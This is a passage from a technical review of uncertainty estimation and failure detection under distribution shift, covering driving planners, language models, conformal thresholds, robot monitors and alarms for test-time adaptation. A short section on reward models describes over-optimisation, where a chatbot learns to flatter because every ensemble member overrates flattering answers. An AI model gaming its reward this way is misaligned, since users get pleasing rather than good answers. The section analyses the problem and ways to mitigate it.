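The same scores did help to find poor predictions, as measured by the error area used in *Shifts 2.0*. An uninformative score would give an area of about half the average error. The ensemble of the simpler design had an average error of 1.082, weighted by the model's confidence in each path, and its area was 0.258, compared with about 0.54 for an uninformative score. The single network did nearly as well relative to its own error, with an area of 0.293 and an average error of 1.164, so most of the ranking ability was present before ensembling.

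This is the reverse of the carotid ultrasound results, where the scores detected the new hospital but not the errors. *Shifts* suggests that the future is very uncertain in all the scenes. A driver who approaches a T-junction without indicating may turn either way in any city, while a car on an empty straight road is easy to predict even in an unfamiliar city.

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) got a much better shift detector from the same data. They split the observed five seconds in half and trained an extra decoder to predict the second half from the first, leaving the original network unchanged. In use, the car has already recorded the second half, so it can compute the decoder's error without labels. The score is the size of the gradient of this error with respect to the inputs of the decoder's last layer, which measures how strongly the internal representation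 would have to change to fit the observed motion.

This score reached an AUROC of 0.710, while the error itself reached only 0.510. In another test, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns from the training part of Argoverse, a second dataset of recorded traffic. Their score then separated right turns from other movements with an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.610 for the best of three older methods. These figures measure how well the methods detect shift, not how well they detect bad predictions. In a highway simulator, the gradient score also predicted collisions one second ahead better than other self-supervised scores did, but one second leaves little time to act.

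### Planning with the most pessimistic network

A planner can use an ensemble to choose a safer path as well as to raise an alarm. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks to imitate an expert driver. For a scene $x$, network $k$ gives each candidate plan $y$ a log-likelihood $\log q_k(y \mid x)$, which is high if the expert would probably drive that way. The planner judges each plan by its lowest score and chooses the plan for which that score is highest:

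$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Suppose three networks score one plan −1, −1 and −10 and another −5, −5 and −5. The first plan has the better average (−4 against −5), but the pessimistic planner chooses the second because no network rates it as very unlikely. Filos and colleagues measure uncertainty by the variance of the scores, which is 18 for the first plan and 0 for the second. The planner could still choose a dangerous plan if all three networks scored it highly.

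On recorded drives in Boston, the average distance between the chosen plan and the driver's path was 3.64 for a single network, 3.39 when the planner averaged the networks' scores and 3.29 for the pessimistic planner. Filos and colleagues did not control how the data were split, so they can't say whether this test contained a shift. Recorded traffic also can't react to a plan, so a small error doesn't prove that the plan would have been safe.

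The driving tests used the CARLA simulator. All networks were trained in one simulated town and then tested in situations missing from their training. The table gives the share of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation. The "most optimistic" planner rates each plan by its highest score.

| Situation | Single network | Most optimistic | Average | Most pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
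| Unusual turns | 74.3% | 68.6% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 70.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Busy town | 47.1% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 62.7% |

The pessimistic and averaging planners each outperformed the other in two situations, but the differences are small compared with the error bars. Both beat the single network in every situation. The optimistic planner used the same networks but was no better overall than a single one, so the benefit depends on how the planner combines the scores. At roundabouts, even the best planner failed on more than half of the trips.

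The planner improves its path step by step using gradients. Choosing from 64 stored paths instead was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but much worse in unfamiliar ones.

Filos and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds earlier. Variance among the networks gave useful warning, but a single network's likelihood did not. They show this in a plot but do not report a false alarm rate, which an engineer would need to set a threshold.

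### Warnings before a car leaves the road

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) counted false alarms. They used the Udacity driving simulator and DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. They trained the networks on about 32,000 images of sunny driving. The tests contained 265 failures in three groups: extreme conditions such as snow at night; milder rain, fog and snow; and sunny drives with deliberately faulty networks.

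The uncertainty score was the variance of the predicted steering angles. The monitor took the highest score in each one-second window and raised an alarm if it exceeded a threshold set using normal driving. The cars drove at 30 miles per hour, and earlier work with this simulator suggested that three seconds' warning is enough to avoid a failure.

In the table, recall is the share of failures that the monitor warned of, and precision is the share of warnings that were correct. SelfOracle, an earlier method, compresses and reconstructs each camera image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliar conditions.

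| Method | Recall, 1 s ahead | Recall, 2 s ahead | Recall, 3 s ahead | Precision, all groups | Precision, extreme group | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 22% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 42% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 100% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 72% | 12.8 ms |

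Dropout and the ensembles predicted almost the same share of failures, but dropout gave far more false alarms. In the extreme group, more than half the warnings from the ensemble of five were false, although according to the abstract, ensembles caught most failures "without any false alarms", even with few members. SelfOracle was more precise in that group and still caught 95% of the failures. It caught only 57% of the failures caused by faulty networks, which is understandable because the sunny images themselves looked normal.

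The ensemble of five was also faster than dropout, because it needed five predictions per image instead of 32. But DAVE-2 takes up only 4.7 megabytes, and five copies of a large network would be harder to run in a car.

These precision figures rest on little data, because Grewal and colleagues measured false alarms on one normal drive per group. They also chose the best settings and thresholds using the same simulations. The thresholds give a better idea of what a passenger would experience. Dropout's threshold allows false alarms in 1% of windows during normal driving, or 36 an hour with one-second windows. The ensembles' threshold allows 0.1%, or about four an hour, which is still too many if the car pulls over each time.

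The study also leaves unclear what the score detected. The failures came from existing simulations, and Grewal and colleagues retrained their own networks to score the images, so different networks were apparently steering the car. A high score could mean that the view was unusual, perhaps because the car was already drifting out of its lane. Such a warning is still useful, but it doesn't show that the steering network was uncertain about its own mistake. The simulated cars also didn't act on the warnings, so the study can't show how many failures the warnings would have prevented.

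### Adapting to a new road

Filos and colleagues also let their planner learn while driving. When the variance among its networks exceeds a threshold, the planner hands control to an expert and then updates the networks on the expert's driving. In the simulator, CARLA's autopilot served as the expert, and the success rate in the hardest situations rose with the number of demonstrations. These updates may make the planner forget what it learned earlier. Because the expert takes over only when the networks disagree, the planner gets no correction for mistakes they all make.

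Test-time adaptation would not need the expert, but none of these driving studies adapted a model to unlabelled images. Consecutive frames from a car's camera show nearly the same street, so they would form unbalanced batches, which distort recalculated batch statistics. Conditions can also change several times during one drive.

In road-scene segmentation, entropy minimisation could make the network more certain overall while it mislabels a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels. Such an error would be hard to notice because road and sky fill most of the image. An engineer would need to compare the adapted network's confidence with its errors separately for each class, using labelled scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

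## Language tasks

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, but a translator or chatbot writes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-token sequences, so no program can compute the entropy over all of them. Many of these sequences also mean the same thing. A model that splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" is uncertain about the wording but not about the answer.

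Model size is another obstacle. Developers often train large language models without dropout, and few can afford to train five from scratch. According to *MARS* (2024), which proposes a way to score generated answers, Kuhn and colleagues reduced the ensemble to a single model in 2023 because general-purpose language models are so large. *MARS* also uses a single model.

### From tokens to a whole answer

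A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of an answer $y$ with $L$ tokens to an input $x$ is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities simply because they multiply more numbers below 1. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore divide by the length:

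$$u(y) = -\frac{1}{L}\log P(y \mid x)$$

If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and $u$ is 0.34. A six-token answer with a probability of 0.8 for every token has a lower product, 0.26, but counts as more certain because its $u$ is 0.22.

Averaging can also hide a single doubtful token. In a 20-token sentence about a medicine, 19 tokens might have a probability of 0.99 and the dose a probability of 0.2. The sentence's $u$ is 0.09, lower than the 0.11 for a sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.9. When one wrong number matters, it helps to check the least likely tokens as well as the average.

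An ensemble can average its members' probabilities at every token or only for complete answers. Suppose one model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1. Averaging at each token gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while averaging the models' probabilities for the complete answer gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Malinin and Gales found that averaging at each token produced slightly better translations and transcripts.

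They also introduced reverse mutual information, the measure of disagreement that *Shifts 2.0* later used for brain scans. For one generated answer, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{L}\left[\log \bar P(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P_m(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\bar P$ is the ensemble's probability and $P_m$ that of member $m$. In the two-model example, averaging at each token gives a value of 0.51. If both models had given every token a probability of 0.9, it would be zero. A system can compute this from answers the ensemble has already written, whereas an exact estimate of ordinary mutual information requires separate samples from every member.

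### Bad translations and foreign sentences

Malinin and Gales trained ten models to translate English to German, ten to translate English to French, and six to transcribe audiobook recordings. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random initialization. In speech recognition, ensembling cut the word error rate from 5.6% to 4.2% on clean recordings and from 14.7% to 11.3% on more difficult ones.

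The error detection test replaced the most uncertain outputs with correct ones and measured how fast quality improved. A score of 0 means the uncertainty was uninformative, and 100 means it ranked the outputs perfectly. The first column averages the entropy over all possible next tokens, and the second uses $u$, which depends only on the tokens the model chose.

| Task | Token entropy | Probability of chosen tokens | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
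|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, books | 61.2 | 65.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Speech, meetings | 57.2 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| English to German | 28.1 | 45.8 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| English to French | 25.9 | 39.0 | 29.8 | 32.4 |

The probability of the chosen tokens was best in every row, including on the meetings, which differed from the training recordings. Entropy also reflects alternatives that the model didn't use, and in translation many of those would have been acceptable. The translation scores are low partly because the quality measure counts words shared with a reference translation, so a good translation that uses different words can get a low rating.

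Disagreement did much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The next table gives each score's AUROC for separating the English test sentences from other inputs to the English–German ensemble.

| Input | Probability of chosen tokens | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| English with the words scrambled | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
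| French | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 |
| German | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 |

When the ensemble received French or German, it copied the input words into its output with high confidence. Its total uncertainty was therefore lower on these sentences than on the English ones it had learned to translate, so the AUROC is far below 0.5. The members' probabilities still differed enough for reverse mutual information to flag most of the French and German sentences. This is one of the clearest cases of disagreement exposing confident errors, although a simple language detector would catch these errors too. The probability of the chosen tokens remains the better score for ranking ordinary bad translations.

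### Asking one model several times

Most recent methods for chatbots ask the same model the same question repeatedly. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how much the responses differ. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues (2024), first groups the responses by meaning. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes how this addresses a weakness of token entropy, which rises when a model paraphrases a correct answer. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

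1. Sample several answers to one question, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Use a second language model to check which answers mean the same, and group them.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares:

$$-\sum_g s_g \log s_g$$

where $s_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$.

Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. Treating the three wordings as different answers gives an entropy of 1.09. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and lowers the entropy to 0.61. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero.

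The samples all come from the same weights, so they show how one model spreads its probability over answers. This makes them equivalent to a single classifier's softmax output, not to an ensemble. Drawing more samples estimates the spread more precisely but can't reveal that the model is wrong. A second model with different weights might expose the error by answering "Canberra" every time, provided it hasn't learned the same mistake.

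### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's greedy answer, which is produced by always choosing the most likely token. Whether an error qualifies depends partly on luck and on the number of samples. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time has a 21% chance of giving it in all 15 samples. At 99%, the chance is 86%.

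Semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.461 and other errors with an AUROC of 0.882, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). If all 15 answers mean the same, their semantic entropy is zero. No correct answer can have a lower value, so an AUROC for self-consistent errors computed from those samples can't exceed 0.5. More worryingly, self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew.

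*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* adds that a model's errors become more consistent when it reasons before answering. It also cites Fu and colleagues (2026), who found that step-by-step reasoning raises confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, and Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to reason become more overconfident when they reason for longer. The first effect can make errors harder to detect from confidence. For example, if average confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.90 on right answers and from 0.60 to 0.85 on wrong ones, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, even if the model also gives more right answers.

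Agreement can also come from the format of a question. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement therefore came from the position of an option rather than its content. The data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions, so the figures are only a rough guide.

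Models offered only through an API, which returns outputs but not weights, often lack version records. Outsiders can sample such a model, shuffle the options, and compare its answers with those of a competitor. Some APIs also return token probabilities. But outsiders can't switch units off, train several copies from different starting points, or examine internal features, so they can't test whether Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble would find the errors that sampling misses. The experiments below all required access to the weights.

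### Code from other projects

A 2024 benchmark compared dropout and ensembles on CodeLlama, a language model for programming. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version to complete Java code and predict method names from the methods' contents. They tested it on code from later dates, other projects and other authors, with three levels of shift for each. In a stronger test, they trained on 2,000 files from one collection and tested on 500 files from a different kind of software, a web platform.

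Monte Carlo dropout used ten forward passes with a dropout rate of 0.1, and the ensemble had five models. The benchmark also included mutation testing and Dissector. Mutation testing makes 100 slightly altered copies of a model and counts how often their answers change. Dissector trains small classifiers on five of the model's intermediate layers and treats a prediction as suspect if support for it doesn't grow from layer to layer.

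All the scores became worse at finding errors as the shift grew. Dropout, the ensemble and Dissector still generally beat softmax confidence, and Dissector was the best at identifying poor predictions. Temperature scaling got worse under stronger shifts, as it did on images. Mutation testing was relatively weak on the web platform code, despite using 100 copies of the model.

Dissector's result is encouraging for large models because the method needs only one pass through the network, plus the small classifiers. But no uncertainty score could make up for a weak model. Rejecting the most uncertain code completions raised the quality of the rest close to 100%. For method names, which CodeLlama predicted much less well, the quality of the remaining predictions stayed far lower.

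### Ensembles of adapters

Fine-tuning changes every weight in a model unless the engineer freezes them and trains a small addition instead. LoRA, the usual way to do this, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. An engineer can therefore train five adapters with different random starts and store them alongside a single copy of the large model, using little extra storage. Each member of the ensemble still needs its own pass through the model to make a prediction.

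The members of a LoRA ensemble, like those of other ensembles of fine-tuned copies, can all inherit the original model's errors. $B$ normally starts at zero, so before training every member gives exactly the same answers as the original model. If that model has learned a false fact and the fine-tuning data don't correct it, all five members will probably repeat it. Disagreement between adapters mostly reflects uncertainty about what they learned from the fine-tuning data. Dropout inside an adapter has a similar limit, since it varies only the adapter's contribution.

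Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B with single rank-8 adapters rather than ensembles. The model chose among lettered options, which turns question answering into classification and avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on easy school science questions. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

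| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (familiar) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 99% |
| SciQ, a different science collection | 92.4% | 0.067 | 99% |
| Hard school science | 79.8% | 0.183 | 98% |
| Everyday common sense | 72.1% | 0.254 | 97% |

On this reading, accuracy fell by more than 20 points from the first row to the last, while confidence fell by only about two, so a user who watched average confidence would hardly have noticed the drop in accuracy. The SciQ result also shows that a new source of questions doesn't necessarily damage calibration.

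Comparisons between calibration methods can depend on how the measure groups predictions. On SciQ, evidential deep learning, which trains a model to output an amount of evidence for each option, had an ECE of 0.023, slightly better than the 0.025 of Xie and colleagues' method. When each group contained the same number of predictions, the order reversed, with errors of 0.055 and 0.031. ECE can also vary widely between runs. After fine-tuning on the hard questions, another method had an average ECE of 0.122 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.105.

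### Reward models under optimisation

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Training the chatbot to earn more reward itself causes a distribution shift, because the chatbot's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on and towards those it scores too highly. Beyond some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

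An ensemble of reward models can help if its members overrate different things. For example, if three models score a plain answer 6, 6 and 6 and a flattering one 9, 9 and 3, the flattering answer has the higher average (7 against 6), but the plain one has the higher minimum (6 against 3). Training on the minimum uses the same idea as the pessimistic planner for cars.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Optimising cautiously, for example by using the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among its members, reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model.

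In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. However, some faults remained because all the members made similar errors. If all three models in the example score the flattering answer 9, its minimum is also 9, and the chatbot learns to flatter.

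This is a harder test than a new hospital or a snowy road, because the optimisation searches for inputs that the ensemble scores too highly. Agreement among the ensemble's members is therefore weaker evidence that a response is good. The result on separate pretraining is also a reason to doubt that several adapters on one model would vary enough, although reward modelling is a different task from answering questions.

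### Training on confidence or majority vote

Test-time adaptation of language models minimizes entropy, as Tent does, but often through reinforcement learning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, which rewards a model for low entropy, averaged over all the tokens in its response. RENT never uses the correct answers, and on most of the benchmarks the model trains on the same questions it is later tested on.

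A related method, TTRL, takes a majority vote among the model's answers and gives a reward of 1 to responses that match the winning answer and 0 to the others. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics (GSM8K), three sets of competition mathematics, and graduate-level science (GPQA). The format reward is a control that rewards the model only for presenting its answer in the correct format.

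| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Format reward | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Random reward | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

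RENT improved the average by 7.5 points, but rewarding responses at random improved it by 2.6, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on rewarding confidence. RENT's lead over majority voting comes almost entirely from AIME, which has only 30 questions. Without AIME, the two averages are 65.4% and 65.6%.

As with Tent, a confident answer gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong. Majority voting has the same problem. Suppose six of ten responses give 12 and four give 15. TTRL rewards the six and pushes the model towards answering 12 every time. If 15 is correct, semantic entropy falls from 0.67 towards zero while the answer stays wrong. The training has then created a self-consistent error, which repeated sampling can't detect.

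Prabhudesai and colleagues show that average confidence and accuracy rose together during training, and describe the two as highly correlated. This supports confidence as a training signal, but it doesn't show that confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones afterwards, because both averages can rise even if the model also becomes more confident in its errors. On AIME, 73% of the answers were still wrong after training on a reward for certainty. Testing whether those errors became harder to detect would require comparing the failure-detection AUROC before and after training, and measuring confidence separately on the answers that stayed wrong.

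## Choosing an estimator, setting its threshold and watching it in use

A limited budget or lack of access often rules out a method, however accurate it is. A hospital can't add dropout to a product if it has no access to the model's weights, and a company without the training data can't train an ensemble. The table compares the three families of methods with softmax confidence from a single network.

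| | Softmax confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | One run | One run, with dropout layers | One run per member, usually five to ten | One run, then updates during use |
| Prediction cost | One pass | Usually 10 to 50 passes | One pass per member | One pass, plus a gradient step in methods like Tent |
| Memory | One network | One network | Every member's weights | One network, the updates and ideally a saved copy |
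| Access needed | Output probabilities | Weights of a network trained with dropout | Training data and the training procedure | Weights and unlabelled inputs from the new setting |
| What it registers | How strongly one network prefers its top class | How much the answer depends on particular units | Members' own uncertainty and their disagreement | Nothing by itself, but it changes the model's confidence |
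| Typical failure | High confidence on unfamiliar inputs | A spread that barely grows under shift, or lower accuracy | Errors that all members share | Growing confidence in errors, or collapse |

### An order of decisions

It makes sense to start with a single network's softmax confidence, with a fitted temperature, and measure how well it ranks errors below correct predictions on labelled data like the data expected in use. This adds almost no computation, and any other method has to rank errors better to justify using more.

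If the budget allows several training runs, the next step is to train an ensemble. Weiss and Tonella also recommend this, and in their tests 20 networks worked about as well as 50. The engineer should check whether the ensemble ranks errors better or only makes fewer of them.

Dropout takes less compute to train than a deep ensemble, but it is riskier because it reduced accuracy in several of the medical and driving tests. An engineer should use it only after comparing it, on shifted data, with the same network trained without dropout. Weiss and Tonella found that dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well. Very high rates made error detection worse, so an engineer should not raise the rate just to get more varied predictions.

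Anyone who adapts a model during use should keep an unadapted copy so they can undo a harmful update. The copy also helps explain a rise in confidence. If only the adapted model becomes more confident on the same inputs, the updates are responsible.

### A threshold from costs

Weiss and Tonella set their thresholds to reject a chosen share of correct predictions. They do not use known errors, because errors collected in advance may not resemble those met in use. Their rule limits unnecessary deferrals under familiar conditions but does not account for the harm an error causes. An operator who can roughly estimate both that harm and the burden of an unnecessary deferral can use the estimates to set the threshold.

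Suppose an accepted error has a loss of 20 and deferring a case to a person has a loss of 1. Accepting a prediction with probability $q$ of being wrong has an expected loss of $20q$, so accepting is better when $q$ is below 1/20, or 5%. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, the confidence threshold should therefore be 95%.

Suppose the system accepts 900 of 1,000 cases and 2% of the accepted predictions are wrong. The 18 errors cost 20 each and the 100 deferrals cost 1 each, for a total of 460. If a shift raises the error rate to 10% and the system still accepts 900 cases, the total rises to 90 × 20 + 100 = 1,900. Deferring every case would cost only 1,000, so the operator needs to recheck the threshold after a shift. A stricter threshold may still be better than deferring everything. If the 500 most confident predictions have an error rate of 3%, accepting only those costs 15 × 20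 + 500 = 800.

A system usually accepts fewer cases under shift, which leaves more for the operator to review, but the error rate among accepted cases may still rise. With the 10% threshold described earlier, the pretrained ImageNet classifiers in Weiss and Tonella's study accepted 79% of ordinary images and were right on 84% of those. They accepted only 54% of corrupted images and were right on 75% of those.

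The cost calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every deferred error. If they miss some, or a backlog delays treatment, a deferral costs more than 1.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It outputs a set of classes instead of a single class. A simple version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
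2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the network's probability for the true class.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of misses to tolerate, and use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

4. For a new input, output every class for which 1 minus the probability is at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. The set is guaranteed to contain the true class at least 95% of the time. This share is called "coverage", and it is different from the share of predictions a supervisor accepts.

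The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new input's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Under a shift, the network often gives the true class a lower probability, so new scores tend to have higher ranks and the sets miss the true class more often. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) notes that exchangeability is difficult to verify and often fails in practice.

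The coverage guarantee can fail even if only the mix of cases changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls when a harder group becomes more common. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true class for 97% of easy cases and 77% of hard ones. Overall coverage is 95% if one case in ten is hard, but 87% if half are.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. The conformal guarantee held on new images from the same clinics. It failed on images from two other clinics, and also when only the proportion of images with tumours changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the other clinics restored it.

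The old threshold carried over much better in the white blood cell study by Mehmood and colleagues. With a target of 95%, coverage was 94.2% on familiar data and 94.1% on the outside collection. Recalibrating on 1,000 outside images raised the outside coverage only to 94.6%. However, the published counts look surprisingly good, since they imply that all 882 single-class answers after recalibration were right, even though the classifier was wrong on 6% of the outside images.

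Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't control the error rate among accepted predictions. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with two classes and a target of 90%. The first system outputs the right class alone for 80% of cases, both classes for 10% and the wrong class alone for 10%. The second outputs both classes for 90% of cases and the wrong class alone for 10%. Both systems meet the target. But if a supervisor accepts only single-class answers, the error rate among the answers it accepts is 11% for the first system and 100% for the second.

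They recommend a different procedure for supervisors, which chooses a confidence threshold that guarantees, with a chosen probability, a minimum accuracy among the accepted predictions. This can require much more labelled data. On the tissue images, calibrating on 10,000 examples allowed higher guaranteed accuracies than calibrating on 1,000.

Some methods try to restore conformal prediction's coverage under shift without new labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates using the model's own predictions as labels, replacing some with random labels where the model is uncertain. This reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The method probably does little about confident errors, because it would mostly treat them as correct labels.

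### Detecting robot failures

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a conformal threshold to warn of robot failures. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Instead of using an ensemble or dropout, Lee and Har make small random changes to the weights $W_0$ of one trained model:

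$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A^{(k)} \bigl(B^{(k)}\bigr)^\top$$

Here $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are thin matrices of random numbers, $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change. The thin matrices save memory, as they do in LoRA, but need no training. The method has four steps:

1. Make four altered versions of the model, and keep each version's changes fixed for a whole run of the robot's task.
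2. At each prediction, compute the variance of the movements proposed by the original and the four altered versions, and average it over the last five predictions. The robot follows only the original model.
3. Record the highest score in each of 50 successful runs under familiar conditions, and use the 49th smallest of these as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

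This guarantees that at most 5% of a robot's successful runs under familiar conditions trigger a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover successful runs in unfamiliar settings or how many failures the monitor catches.

Lee and Har tested the threshold on 6,000 simulated runs in which they had moved objects, altered their appearance or changed the surroundings. The score separated failed from successful runs with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling several movements from the unaltered model. The weakest result was 0.640, in one group of tasks with moved objects. On average, alarms for detected failures came a little over halfway through the run.

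Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.760. The share of failures missed and the share of successful runs with a false alarm therefore add up to 48 percentage points. If 5% of successful runs had triggered a false alarm, the monitor would have missed 43% of failures.

Lee and Har tested the method with a black cup on a real robot trained to put a green cup in a box. Over 50 runs, the method's AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a method that measures how unfamiliar the model's internal representation is. The second method had averaged 0.736 in simulation, so its advantage may not extend beyond this narrow task. The strength of the random changes also needs tuning. In preliminary runs with the green cup, AUROC was 0.750 at a strength of 0.1 but 0.400 at 0.3. Choosing the strength this way requires some recorded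 failures.

### An alarm for adapting models

A fixed threshold is a poor fit for an adapting model, because each update can change its confidence. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm that needs no labels from the new setting. It is meant to go off when the model's average error rate since deployment exceeds the original model's error rate on familiar data by more than a set tolerance. In their main experiments, the tolerance was 5 percentage points:

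1. Keep 1,000 labelled examples of familiar data. Find the uncertainty threshold that best separates the original model's errors from its correct predictions on them, and record the share $b$ of examples that are above the threshold but correctly classified.
2. After each update, run the adapted model on the same examples and choose a new threshold.
3. Compute the share $a$ of new inputs above the threshold, averaged since deployment.
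4. Use $a - b$ as a lower bound on the error rate, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the familiar error rate plus the tolerance, after allowing for chance.

Suppose the error rate on familiar data is 10% and $b$ is 4%. If $a$ reaches 30%, the error rate should be at least 26%, above the limit of 15%. The allowance for chance holds across all checks together, so an operator can check after every batch without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues limited that risk to 20% over the whole period.

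The bound relies on the assumption that the increase in correct predictions above the threshold, compared with familiar data, is no larger than the share of errors below it. A shift that raises the model's uncertainty without making its predictions wrong can violate this assumption and cause a false alarm. Confident errors fall below the threshold and make the bound too low, so the alarm may come late or never. Checking the assumption requires labels from the new setting.

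Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods, including Tent and SAR. The alarm went off within 25 steps for all four on images with the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It did not go off on ordinary ImageNet photographs or on satellite images from later years, where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance.

The alarm also went off soon after Tent was deliberately made to collapse with a very high learning rate. This probably worked because the collapsed model also failed on the stored examples, so the recalculated threshold flagged nearly every input. For methods that adapt only the last layer, the uncertainty-based alarm failed under severe shift, and one based on distance to the nearest class representation worked better.

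Averaging the error rate over all batches since deployment can delay the alarm after a long good period. If the error rate is 10% for 900 batches and then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 129 batches to pass 15%. Any allowance for chance variation makes the delay longer.

### Signs of trouble and the audit of accepted cases

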